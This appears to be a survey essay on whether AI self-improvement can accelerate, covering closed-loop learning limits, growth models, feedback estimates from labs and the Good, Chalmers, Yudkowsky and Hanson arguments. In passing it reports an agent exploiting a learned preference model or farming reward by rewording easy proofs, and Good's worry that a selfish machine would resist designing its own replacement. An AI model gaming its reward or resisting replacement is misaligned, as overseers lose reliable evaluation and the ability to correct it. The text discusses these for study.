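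Finzi and colleagues propose a different measure, epiplexity, the amount of structure a learner with limited computing power can extract from data. Computation can increase it, but they caution that high epiplexity doesn't guarantee good performance on any particular task.

*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim, 2026) explains the difference with a search through a list. Suppose one of 1,024 positions contains a 1 and the rest contain 0. The list determines the position of the 1, which takes 10 bits to specify. Before checking any positions, a learner has 0 of those bits. After checking half, it has 5.5 on average, and after checking all of them, it has 10. The search makes the information usable to the learner without changing how much the list contains.

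Yampolskiy also argues, more broadly, that an agent able to produce a smarter agent must already have been as smart. Yudkowsky had dismissed this kind of reasoning as the claim that "Einstein's mother must have been one heck of a physicist". The argument also leaves out time. A program that can find a faster version of itself could, in principle, already solve every problem the faster version can, but it might take a century.

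A closed system can't learn facts about the outside world that its starting data don't contain, because processing data never adds information about where the data came from. It also can't determine for every program whether that program will finish, although Yudkowsky points out that observing the world wouldn't help with that either.

A closed system may still stop improving. Yampolskiy gives the example of a program that makes other programs faster and then works on its own code. The first pass might speed it up by 20% and the second by 3%, and after a few more there would be nothing left to gain. The program would stop improving long before Mahoney's limit mattered.

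### The best copy is an identical one

When a language model trains only on its own output, the training itself provides no reason to improve. Zenil and colleagues show this with the usual training loss, which penalizes a model for giving low probability to the text it sees. If the current model produces text with distribution Q and its successor has distribution R, the successor's average loss is

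H(Q) + D(Q‖R)

H(Q) depends only on the current model, Q, so the successor, R, can't change it. D(Q‖R) measures how much the successor differs from the current model. It is never negative and is zero only when the two are the same, so the best possible successor is an exact copy.

Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly 70% of the time. A successor trained on those answers gets its lowest loss, 0.88 bits per answer, by also being right 70% of the time. If it were right 90% of the time, its loss would be 1.10 bits, so training would lower its accuracy toward 70%.

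Real training uses a limited sample, so the successor changes by chance. In the simplest version, where each generation copies the frequencies in N samples from the last, an average of 1/N of the remaining diversity disappears each time. This loss is one cause of the model collapse seen in experiments.

Outside data can correct the drift even as its share of the training mix shrinks toward zero, if it doesn't shrink too quickly. Suppose real data makes up 1/2 of the mix in the first generation, 1/3 in the second, 1/4 in the third and so on. After 99 generations, only 1% of the model's original error remains. If the shares are instead 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the error never falls below half its original size. Zenil and colleagues make this point against the claim that the share of real data has to stay above some minimum. But even perfect correction only makes the model match the outside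 data, which is not unlimited growth.

Zenil and colleagues' argument rules out less than their paper's full title suggests. The title states that self-improvement and the singularity "are not near without symbolic model synthesis". They define this synthesis as building and testing explicit programs, equations or causal models, and they accept that a neural network could do it. They also count the rules of chess, a proof checker or a measured running time as an outside signal, even if the system generates all of its own data. The argument therefore applies to a loop in which the same family of models writes the material, sets the target and judges the result. They don't put the latest commercial systems in that category.

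### Schaul's three conditions

Schaul (2024), in *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games*, is more optimistic. Schaul, a researcher at Google DeepMind, considers an agent inside a closed system and an observer outside who measures how well it performs. The observer can't send anything in, so the agent has to learn from a substitute inside the system, such as a reward or a critic. Schaul argues that the agent can master any capability under three conditions:

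- **Feedback.** The internal signal has to be informative enough to learn from, and it has to keep agreeing with what the observer wants.
- **Coverage.** The agent has to keep producing experience that is varied enough to include whatever the observer cares about.
- **Capacity.** It needs enough memory and computing power.

Schaul writes that without feedback the process is "merely one of self-modification". Feedback alone isn't enough, because a critic can rank good behavior above bad even if the agent never tries the good behavior. Novelty search has the opposite problem, producing plenty of variety without feedback about the goal.

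Schaul's example is a system that tries to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. An agent writes proofs, a proof checker tests them, and the agent earns a point for each new proof of a statement on a list. The agent can also invent and save lemmas (smaller results that help prove larger ones), and over time it might collect enough to prove the hypothesis. AI did help to prove the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, but this isn't evidence that a closed loop like Schaul's would have found the proof.

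Even in mathematics, the problem of feedback is only partly solved. A proof checker can confirm that a proof is correct but not that it is worth having, so an agent that earns a point for every new proof could collect points forever by rewording easy ones. Outside mathematics, Schaul thinks no current method of training language models provides sufficient feedback. Human preferences reflect what people want, but they come from outside the system. A model of those preferences can be part of the system, but the agent can learn to exploit it.

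Schaul proposes having the agent play many narrow "language games", each with its own scoring rule, because it is easier to write a reliable score for one game than for everything. The agent could eventually invent its own games, but then something has to judge which ones are worth playing, and Schaul concedes that this larger game of choosing games has no well-defined feedback. Few researchers have attempted anything so open-ended. Nearly all the papers in the survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* concern systems that improve against a fixed outside standard.

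Schaul's conditions are a useful checklist, but they are nearly true by definition, since feedback, coverage and capacity count as sufficient only if the agent succeeds. Schaul sets aside the third condition, capacity, on the grounds that computing power may keep growing exponentially. That growth would come from outside the system, so a system that improved faster and faster under these conditions wouldn't necessarily be accelerating by itself.

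### The limit on matrix multiplication

Some tasks have a limit that no feedback or computing power can change. Multiplying two n-by-n matrices (square tables of numbers) takes about n³ arithmetic operations with the method that students learn. Over several decades, researchers reduced the exponent from 3 to about 2.37, and many expected it to eventually reach 2.

Andreas Maier describes what happened next in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026). In October 2026, OpenAI published a method with an exponent of 9/4, or 2.25, which outside researchers have since re-proved. On November 24, it released an AI-generated proof that no method can have a lower exponent. For matrices with 10,000 rows, and ignoring constant factors, the exponents work out as follows:

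| Exponent | Operations |
|---|---|
| 3 | 1 trillion |
| 2.37 | 3 billion |
| 2.25 | 1 billion |

This limit matters to self-improving AI because neural networks spend much of their computing time on matrix multiplication. No system, however intelligent, can get the exponent below 9/4 for multiplying large matrices exactly, whatever numbers they contain. It can still reduce the constant factors, which often matter more at practical sizes, build faster chips, accept approximate answers, exploit matrices with a special structure, or redesign itself to need fewer multiplications. The proof therefore limits one kind of improvement but not capability in general.

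Gains toward a fixed limit have to shrink, but the history of this problem shows that it is hard to locate the limit from the shrinking gains alone. OpenAI's method lowered the exponent to 2.25 after decades of tiny improvements had made it reasonable to guess from the curve that it was leveling off near 2.37. A separate proof was needed to establish that it would go no lower.

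## When does each improvement make the next one come faster?

The limit on matrix multiplication determines where one kind of improvement must stop, but not how quickly a system gets there. The speed depends on how much each gain helps produce the next. Several researchers have modeled this feedback in capability growth with equations, and in 2026 they began to get measurements to put into them.

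In the simplest model, the speed of improvement depends on current capability raised to a power:

dI/dt = a × Iᵖ

Here, I is capability, t is time in years, a is a constant and p is the strength of the feedback. Suppose a is 1 and capability starts at 1.

- With p = 1/2, the square root of I rises by half a unit a year, so I = (1 + t/2)².
- With p = 1, the natural logarithm of I rises by 1 a year, so I = eᵗ.
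- With p = 2, 1/I falls by 1 a year, so I = 1/(1 − t). Since 1/I starts at 1, it reaches zero after exactly one year, when I becomes infinite.

| Years | p = 1/2 | p = 1 | p = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 2.10 | 2.46 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 2.24 | 2.69 | 100 |
| 1 | 2.25 | 2.72 | Infinite |
| 10 | 36 | 22,026 | No value |

Only the last curve reaches infinity in a finite time. The first also grows without limit, but each doubling takes about 41% longer than the one before. With p = 1, every doubling takes 0.69 years.

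Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025) prove in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* that any system improving at least this fast blows up if p is above 1, and that it can't if p is 1 or less and a stays bounded. From a starting value of 1, the blow-up comes after at most 1/(a(p − 1)) years, which can be a long time. If p is 1.01 and a is 1, a system improving at exactly this rate takes 100 years to blow up. After ten years its capability is about 37,600, less than twice the 22,026 that ordinary exponential growth would give.

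A growth rate can also keep rising without capability reaching infinity in finite time. If capability I starts at e and improves at a speed of I × ln I, it equals e raised to the power eᵗ at time t. Capability is then finite at every t, even though its growth rate rises forever.

### Twelve months, then six, then three

With p = 2, each doubling takes half as long as the last, because a system that is twice as capable improves four times as fast but has twice as far to go to its next doubling. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the next takes 6, then 3 and so on. After n doublings, 24 × (1 − 1/2ⁿ) months have passed, so the total never exceeds 24 months.

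The tenth doubling would take about 17 hours, the twentieth about a minute, and the thirtieth 0.06 seconds. Long before that, the time needed to build and test a successor would limit the pace. If that takes at least a week, the first six doublings still fit into just under 24 months, but every later one takes a week. Growth from then on is exponential, which is extremely fast at this rate but never becomes infinite in a finite time.

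Energy limits would probably also stop weekly doubling before long. Erasing one bit of information at room temperature takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, a minimum called Landauer's limit, so a one-gigawatt data center can't erase more than about 3.5 × 10²⁹ bits a second. Real chips use far more energy than this minimum. Jafari and colleagues also include limits on cooling, how fast memory can supply data, and how fast data can move in and out. In their model, the tightest limit restricts the speed of improvement.

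### Feedback through computing power and money

Computing power can also be part of the feedback, because a more capable system may earn or attract more of it. Jafari and colleagues add the direct feedback to the feedback through computing power, data and energy to get a total, p. A blow-up is possible only if p stays above 1.

Suppose the direct feedback is 0.7, a 1% gain in capability also brings 0.8% more computing power, and each 1% of extra computing power speeds up improvement by 0.5%. The extra computing power adds 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, for a total of 1.1. If the local grid then has no more electricity to sell, the 0.4 disappears and the total falls to 0.7.

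In the model, a company can borrow only in proportion to its capital, and the prices of chips and electricity rise as it orders more of them. Its capital therefore grows at most exponentially.

A cap on power doesn't always prevent a blow-up in these equations. The theorem also requires that, at a fixed level of power, the speed of improvement rises no more than roughly in proportion to capability. If better software alone gave p = 2, the equation for a single data center would still blow up. No real machine can become infinitely capable, so the equation would stop being accurate at some point, but we couldn't use the power cap to predict when.

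Jafari and colleagues suggest estimating p from benchmark results. The estimate depends on how one scales the losses on those benchmarks, although they claim it doesn't. Suppose an agent fails half its tasks, and its failure rate falls by 10 percentage points a year. The share of tasks it solves rises in a straight line, which means p = 0. But the number of tasks it attempts per failure rises from 2 to 2.5, 3.3, 5 and 10 in successive years and becomes infinite after five years, which is the p = 2 curve. An estimate of p therefore means little until somebody justifies the choice of scale.

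### A reproduction number for improvement

Mikhail Burtsev, in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, measures capability by how cheaply a system can do a fixed set of tasks, on a logarithmic scale. He then defines a reproduction number:

R = (gain in research productivity × share that survives) / rate at which progress gets harder

The gain is how much a small step in capability could raise the productivity of later research. Only part of it survives development. For example, an AI's idea may fail evaluation or never make it into the next model. The same step also uses up some of the easier improvements.

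Suppose a step could make research 3% more productive, but only half of that gain survives, and further progress becomes 1% harder. R is then 1.5, so gains grow from one development cycle to the next. If R were below 1, they would shrink. Turing's branching number has the same threshold.

Amplification also takes time, because a better model can't help until people have trained it, tested it and put it to work. If this cycle takes six months and R is 1.5, a small head start can grow by at most half in each cycle. It therefore doubles no faster than every

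6 × (ln 2 / ln 1.5) ≈ 10.3 months

The head start is the gap between a system with some improvement and the same system without it, so total capability may double faster or more slowly than the head start does. Working faster within each cycle brings the doubling time closer to the limit but never below it. The following times come from solving Burtsev's equation with the same R and cycle length. Without feedback, research at the reference speed would become about 2.7 times as hard each year.

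| Speed of research | Time for a head start to double |
|---|---|
| Reference speed | 28 months |
| 10 times as fast | 12 months |
| 100 times as fast | 10.5 months |

Cutting the cycle to three months would lower the limit itself to about 5 months. Once research is moving quickly, faster training and testing could therefore matter more than hiring more researchers.

### Fast progress that fades, and amplification that ends

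A larger research budget produces gains sooner, but it also uses up the easy ones sooner. In Burtsev's basic model these effects cancel, and R stays the same. A well-funded laboratory with an R of 0.8 can make very rapid progress even though the effect of each gain fades. A laboratory with an R of 1.05 may be amplifying its gains too slowly for anyone to notice.

Burtsev ran the model with different strengths of feedback to show its effect over time. He assumed that the current approach to AI has a limit, with human-level AI halfway to it and superintelligence 80% of the way.

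| Feedback | Highest R | Years to human-level AI | Years to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 24.0 | 96.0 |
| Weak | 0.18 | 21.4 | 74.1 |
| Moderate | 1.06 | 12.9 | 24.7 |
| Strong | 2.1 | 8.4 | 11.1 |
| Very strong | 5.3 | 4.5 | 5.0 |

These results are not forecasts, because Burtsev chose the strengths of feedback for illustration and took the 24 years from expert surveys with median dates around 2050, which may well be too late. The comparisons are more useful than the dates. For example, weak feedback brings superintelligence forward by 22 years even though it never amplifies anything.

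Amplification also ends in every run that has it. Progress gets harder at a rate of 2/(1 − x), where x is the share of the distance to the limit that the system has covered. The rate rises from 2 at the start to 4 at the halfway point and 20 at 90%, so R eventually falls below 1 however strong the feedback is. With moderate feedback, R is above 1 only between about 11% and 30% of the way to the limit. With strong feedback, R falls below 1 at about 67%, after human-level AI but before superintelligence.

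These conclusions assume a fixed limit. A new architecture or training method could raise that limit and start another period of amplification. The model therefore gives good reasons to expect spurts within one approach to AI, but it can't show that there is a final ceiling.

Laboratories can also amplify one another's gains. Suppose each of two laboratories has an R of 0.7 on its own, and each gain in one also produces a gain 0.4 times as large in the other. A gain shared equally between them then grows by a factor of 1.1 per cycle, although it would shrink in either laboratory alone. Someone who measured only one laboratory could miss this growth.

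### Adding up the feedback loops

Economists have reached nearly the same threshold by a different method. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) starts with algorithmic efficiency, which rises when a model of a given capability takes less computing power to train. By one measure, the training time needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 by 2026.

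Better algorithms affect the discovery of further ones in two ways. They change how hard the next discovery is, and they produce more capable AI, which can help with the research. The strength of each effect is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. Progress accelerates by itself if

direct effect + (effect of algorithms on capability × effect of capability on discovery) > 1

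Suppose a 1% improvement in algorithms directly raises the rate of discovery by 0.4%. It also raises capability by 2%, and each 1% increase in capability raises the rate of discovery by 0.2%. The total effect on the rate of discovery is 0.4 + 2 × 0.2 = 0.8%, which is less than 1%, so the growth rate of algorithms falls over time. If AI becomes more useful in research and the 0.2% rises to 0.35%, the total becomes 1.1%, which is more than 1%, so the growth rate rises over time.

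This sum is p from the simple equation, except that it can change as the system improves. It also converts into Burtsev's reproduction number, R. With a direct effect of 0.4, progress gets harder at a rate of 1 − 0.4 = 0.6, so R rises from 0.4/0.6 = 0.67 to 0.7/0.6 = 1.17. The sum and R cross their thresholds at the same point.

In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, economists have found a direct effect well below 1. If AI research is similar, any self-sustaining acceleration has to come from AI helping with the research. Cunningham and colleagues point out that even automating all of AI research wouldn't guarantee acceleration of this kind, because ideas might get harder to find more quickly than the AI gets better at finding them.

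### What can weaken the loop

The elasticities hold only while no other input runs short. If AI can write and test code but people still have to decide which ideas are worth pursuing, human labor may run short. More AI work then mostly adds to the backlog of decisions.

Experiments need computing power as well. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 10% of its research computing power in 2024 on final training runs and the other 90% on experiments. If every new idea needs a large experiment, doubling the number of ideas won't double the number of discoveries.

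Some algorithms also help only in large training runs. In an extreme version of the model, capability is T × min(A, T), where T is training compute and A is the quality of the algorithms. With T fixed at 10, raising A from 1 to 10 raises capability from 10 to 100, but raising A further adds nothing. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026), the researcher Tom Davidson agrees that this weakens the case for acceleration from software alone. He expects the effect to be small, because companies probably measure their algorithmic progress every few months, and training runs don't grow much in that time.

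Data may be the biggest obstacle to accelerating self-improvement. Patel and Han trained small models using every combination of methods and public datasets from different years (*Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, 2026). Between 2019 and 2025, better data reduced the computing power needed for a given test score by a factor of 12.0, compared with 3.7 for better models. An AI that improved only the model's design would therefore miss the larger source of these gains. Improvements could still speed up later ones, since AI can also filter data and create training tasks, and the result may differ for very large models.

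The loop can also be stronger for some steps than for others. Suppose a training process has two steps that each take 50 hours, and AI can speed up only the second. Making that step 10 times as fast cuts the total from 100 hours to 55, and making it 100 times as fast cuts it to 50.5. However fast the second step gets, the whole process can't become more than twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues expect this to produce "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates until the step that hasn't sped up takes most of the time.

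For similar reasons, AI might improve at an accelerating rate at optimizing code, where tests give quick results, but not at most other work. They think such narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than broad acceleration.

Better models bring in revenue that pays for more chips and data, which can relieve some of these shortages. This loop may already speed up progress. But self-sustaining acceleration has to continue with outside inputs fixed, so growth that depends on buying more computing power each year doesn't qualify.

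### Fifteen percent needed, nine percent estimated

Cunningham and colleagues put rough numbers into their condition using the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks. For a sense of its units, Epoch AI, the research group that publishes it, gives GPT-5 a score of 150 in August 2025 and GPT-5.4 Pro about 159 in March 2026. The calculation has three parts, which have to multiply to more than 1:

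- **Return to research.** Algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled each year, and so have the inputs to research, such as staff and computing power. The ratio of the two growth rates is 1.
- **Effect of algorithms on capability.** Multiplying efficiency by 2.7 adds about 6.5 points to the index.
- **Effect of capability on research.** This has to be more than 1/6.5, or about 0.15 per point.

Progress would accelerate by itself if a model that scored one point higher made research about 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores about one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so for this to happen at Anthropic, switching to Opus 4.8 would have to make research there about 15% more productive.

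Engineers' productivity has actually grown by an estimated 9% per point. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI sped up engineers. In 2026, Anthropic's engineers estimated that AI made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded, while 15% per point would have required more than a ninefold gain.

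The 9% is probably too high for the whole period. It relies on people's estimates of their own productivity, and engineering is only part of research. A survey by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found gains of 1.4 to 2 times among technical workers, and a twofold gain would mean only 4.4% per point. METR's *Notes* lists an argument by Thomas Kwa that an eightfold rise in the code Anthropic's staff merge each day implies a productivity gain of more than twofold, so much of the extra code does not translate into extra research.

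But an average can hide a recent rise in the return. If the whole fourfold gain had come during the last 8 of the 16 points, the return over those points would have been about 19%. Nobody has measured the return that finely, but Cunningham and colleagues think it is rising.

The 15% threshold is just as uncertain. Epoch AI warns that algorithmic efficiency may be improving tenfold a year or more, and that changing the assumptions can shift some estimates by nearly a factor of ten. With tenfold progress and the other inputs unchanged, the return to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold would drop to around 7%, below the estimated 9%. If research inputs are growing faster than assumed, the threshold rises. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used for internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. That suggests the company finds AI much more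 useful in research, but it also means some of its progress comes from using more computing power.

The calculation is therefore reasonable evidence that AI progress was not, on average, accelerating by itself between early 2025 and mid-2026, but weak evidence about the end of 2026, when the models and the way companies used them had changed.

### A twofold speed-up at Anthropic

In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Davidson discusses more recent evidence from a METR report on Anthropic in November 2026. He divides the feedback into stages: more capable AI does more research work, more work produces more research progress, and that progress produces more capable AI. He thinks the first stage is much stronger than he had believed.

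On the second, Davidson notes that AI has already made research about twice as fast without running short of computing power. This counts against the view that experiments would hold up progress almost immediately, but he says the shortage could still come later.

Something other than AI assistance may have caused much of the recent speed-up. A recent post in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that the blogger nostalgebraist began in 2024, points out that OpenAI's scores began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced models that reason at length before answering. Anthropic's scores sped up by a similar amount in late 2025. On this account, Anthropic benefited from the same training method a year later, and its coding agents needn't have caused the change.

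Epoch AI found that progress sped up on three of four capability measures around the time reasoning models appeared. Coding agents were then too weak to explain much of the speed-up. A new method should produce a single speed-up followed by a steady trend, whereas self-sustaining feedback should keep raising the growth rate. The data since late 2025 are too sparse to tell which is happening.

### OpenAI's pretraining record

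On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's record of pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) and proposed that AI developers use pretraining loss as a shared measure for safety standards. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The loss is lower when the model predicts unseen text better.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, METR, 2026) fits two straight lines to the losses of 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same held-out sample of OpenAI's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year from February 2026 onward, which is 7.1 times as fast. If the loss is measured in natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability that a model gave to the correct next piece of text rose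 by about 2% a year before the change and 17% a year after it.

This is a real break in the trend if the measurements are sound. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) raises some doubts about them. The sample of held-out code is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve may be an artifact. OpenAI also changed how it divides text into pieces when it introduced GPT-4o. Longer pieces are harder to predict, so the change could have hidden some earlier progress and made the first line too flat.

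Even a perfectly measured break wouldn't show what caused it. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) offers an explanation that needs no feedback from AI. In this account, OpenAI had trouble scaling up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem around March 2026 and applied two years of accumulated research at once. It also had spare computing power for a series of larger training runs. gw doesn't claim this definitely happened, but considers it the default explanation unless another proves better.

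The backlog explanation fits the flat part of the curve well. According to Don't Worry About the Vase, the loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Clearing a backlog that long could produce a steep drop, which should then level off. If feedback is strong, the loss should instead keep falling quickly after the backlog is gone, even if computing power stops growing. Less than a year of data can't settle this, and OpenAI's computing power changed during that time.

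Loss also fails to measure a large part of capability. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards a model for successful answers. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) makes the same general point and publishes Anthropic's loss curve. A company could therefore have strong feedback in reinforcement learning that would not appear in its pretraining record.

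The opposite mismatch also occurs. OpenAI's loss has broken its earlier trend, but the Epoch index has not. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports a hypothesis that METR researchers proposed on December 5. They suggest that models differ in how much they benefit from writing longer answers, so a model can be much better at prediction without a matching rise in its benchmark scores. The hypothesis comes from a research note that had less review than METR's full reports.

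Measuring the feedback directly would take an experiment inside an AI company. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a randomized trial of how much researchers' productivity rises with extra capability. They also suggest varying how much labor and experimental computing power teams receive, perhaps using AI agents as the labor to reduce the cost. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

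## Does the argument for an intelligence explosion depend on an unchecked search?

Researchers want to measure this feedback largely because of I. J. Good's argument that machines designing better machines would set off an intelligence explosion. His argument is about runaway capability, and it depends on having a way to pick out better designs and on gains that don't shrink too quickly from one generation to the next. It doesn't require the system to lack a goal, which would probably make an explosion less likely.

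### Good's argument

Good's 1965 version takes three sentences. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, quotes all of them, and they come to this:

1. An ultraintelligent machine would far outdo any human at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines could design even better ones, and would leave human intelligence far behind.

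Step 2 requires selection, since designing something means choosing one plan over others because it should work better. A machine that produced endless variations on its own code but couldn't tell good ones from bad would not outdo people at design, so it wouldn't be ultraintelligent by Good's definition.

The steps do support a series of ever better machines. If people built the first one and it designs better than they do, it can build something better than itself, and its successor can do the same. But each gain could be smaller than the last. In an example from Chalmers, a 10% increase in intelligence leads to a 5% increase in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Compounded, the gains in that endless series total about 21%.

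In an earlier version of the argument, the goal more clearly comes from people. Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, imagined people educating a machine, teaching it how it was built, and asking it to design "a far more economical and larger machine". He also worried that a selfish machine might not want to design its own replacement, as Salib argued six decades later. Good's solution was to let the machine improve itself instead, for example by becoming larger.

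I. J. Good also considered when a machine should reinforce its own behavior. He suggested that a machine that sorts objects into classes could check whether the members of each class also share properties it didn't use for sorting. If it sorts mushrooms by color and shape, then finds that each group has a distinctive smell, the groups probably reflect a real difference. The machine can run this check without a person, but the properties of the mushrooms, not the machine, determine the result.

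Good used "explosive" to mean much faster than any science had developed before, which is a weaker claim than growth to infinity. He guessed the explosion would happen in 1978, and in 1965 he still expected an ultraintelligent machine before 2000. The failed dates suggest he underestimated how hard the first machine would be to build, but they are little evidence of what would follow it.

### The proportionality thesis

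Chalmers divides the argument into stages. "AI" is a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" is more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" is as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse. He argues that AI will arrive, that AI+ will follow because people can usually improve a method that works, and that AI+ will lead to AI++.

The last stage depends on what he calls the proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If one machine is 10% more intelligent than another, the best machine it can design is also at least 10% more intelligent than the best the other can design. At 10% per generation, intelligence grows a hundredfold in 49 generations, so the argument needs the thesis to hold only for a limited number of generations.

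The argument for an intelligence explosion concerns what a system can design, and designing includes recognizing the better design. Suppose a system writes 1,000 possible successors and doesn't know which one is an improvement. It has produced a better successor but can't reliably choose it.

Chalmers also assumes that a system will use its abilities if it has enough motivation and circumstances allow. He lists a lack of motivation among the "defeaters" that could prevent an explosion, and considers motivational defeaters the most likely kind. So in his version of the argument, an AI's lack of a goal is a reason to expect no explosion, unless something else drives it to build successors. Omohundro argues that agents with goals will want to improve themselves, which would supply the missing motive.

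Chalmers shows that the argument does not require a single quantity called intelligence. It requires an ability, such as programming, that helps create systems with more of the same ability. It also requires that the abilities people care about, such as scientific reasoning, rise along with it. Either condition can fail. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* finds that good coding agents are often poor at rewriting agents, which is a small example of the first condition failing.

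### How good does the selection have to be?

The argument doesn't need a perfect gate, which is fortunate, because Moser and colleagues proved that no automated gate can judge every candidate correctly. A simple calculation gives a sense of what it does need. Suppose a system with a capability of 1 considers 100 changes in turn, and each would either raise its capability by 10% or lower it by 10%. This is where it typically ends up:

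| Gate | Half of the changes are improvements | One in ten is an improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 0.61 | 0.0002 |
| Right 75% of the time | 9.6 | 0.19 |
| Right 99% of the time | 106 | 2.3 |
| Always right | 117 | 2.6 |

Without a gate to reject bad changes, the system gets worse even when half of the changes are good, because a 10% gain followed by a 10% loss leaves it 1% below where it started. When good changes are rare, as they usually are in working software, the system still declines with a gate that is right three times out of four.

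However, none of these systems accelerates. Even with the perfect gate, growth is exponential at a steady average rate, because the changes never become larger, more frequent or more likely to help. For an explosion, accepted changes must make later changes larger, more frequent or more likely to help, or must improve the gate. In the right-hand column, a system that raised its gate's accuracy from 75% to 99% would go from decline to growth even if its proposed changes were no better than before.

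### Thinking faster and thinking better

A machine can also produce more just by running faster. In *Self-improving AI*, Hall (2007) calculated that if hardware kept improving at its historical rate, a human-level AI would run 1,000 times as fast as a person ten years after it first appeared. It could read an average book in a second and finish a college course in ten minutes. But it might still understand nothing that a person couldn't, given enough time.

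The computer scientist Marcus Hutter made this distinction central to his 2012 paper *Can Intelligence Explode?*, a response to Chalmers. He asked what an explosion would look like to people outside a society of simulated minds and to the minds inside it. If everything inside sped up equally, the inhabitants would notice no change in their own world but would see the outside world slow down.

For example, suppose the simulated minds need two years of their own time to double their computer's speed. In outside time, each doubling takes half as long as the last, so the speed heads toward infinity within four years. The minds still experience two years per doubling, so they never reach the end of the fourth outside year.

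Outsiders would also have trouble judging whether the minds were becoming more intelligent. Hutter pointed out that information compressed as far as possible looks like random noise to anyone who can't decode it. So a society of brilliant minds might look much the same to outsiders as a machine free-associating at enormous speed. To tell them apart, people would need results they could check, such as a working design or a proof.

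### Yudkowsky and Hanson

Yudkowsky (2013) makes the most detailed case for large returns in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. He asks how much extra thinking ability a system gains when it uses its thinking to improve itself. He illustrates this with the first nuclear reactor, which physicists started in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron led to an average of 1.0006 more, and the reaction doubled every two minutes. It would have doubled every tenth of a second at the same ratio if some of the neutrons had not been delayed.

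Yudkowsky doesn't claim that minds behave like uranium. He uses the reactor to separate three possibilities:

- **A fizzle.** Returns are so poor that reinvesting adds almost nothing. If a million units of thought improve a system by the base-10 logarithm of a million, it gains 6 units. Starting again with 1,000,006 units, it would gain 6.000003.
- **Combustion.** Returns are just high enough to sustain growth, as in the world economy, and AI gradually raises the growth rate.
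- **An explosion.** Returns are high and come quickly, because an AI can rewrite its software or get more computers without waiting for anyone to build a new chip factory.

He gives two main reasons to expect high returns. The first is that evolution from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* didn't take ten times as long as evolution from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so large gains in intelligence apparently didn't become drastically harder. The second is that people have used their discoveries to improve their tools and institutions but couldn't use them to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons, while an AI could make the equivalent changes to itself.

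The evolutionary evidence is fairly weak, because it comes from one lineage, and only a successful lineage could ask the question. The second reason is stronger, but it shows only that AI has an option people lacked, not how much that option would help. Both reasons involve selection, since evolution kept what survived and Yudkowsky's AI chooses investments that serve its goals.

Hanson and Yudkowsky had already debated the question on a blog in 2008. Hanson opened with an imaginary company, UberTool, that plans to build tools that improve one another, keep the improvements secret, and outgrow the rest of the economy. He doubted that investors should believe the plan. Tools help improve other tools all the time, but bursts of mutual improvement usually run out, and Hanson counted at most three in human history that had greatly changed the world's growth rate. Most useful improvements come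 from many firms, which trade with and copy one another, so one firm rarely gets far ahead.

Hanson compared UberTool with Douglas Engelbart, whose team developed the computer mouse and hoped that better tools would make them better at building tools. The tools did help, but the team never got far ahead of everyone else. Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's tools left his team's brains unchanged, and that the loop was therefore missing its most important part.

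According to Yudkowsky's 2013 paper, Hanson predicted that AI would lead the world economy to double in between a month and a year. He mainly disagreed that a single system would cause this growth alone.

Yudkowsky and Hanson also drew different lessons from EURISKO, the program that rewrote its own heuristics. Yudkowsky thought its improvements didn't lead to enough further improvements because it lacked the insight that lets people skip most of the bad options. He concluded that access to your own code isn't enough. Hanson preferred Lenat's own lesson, that EURISKO knew too little about the world and a clever design couldn't make up for it. Collecting knowledge takes a long time and involves many people, which fits Hanson's view that progress is widely spread.

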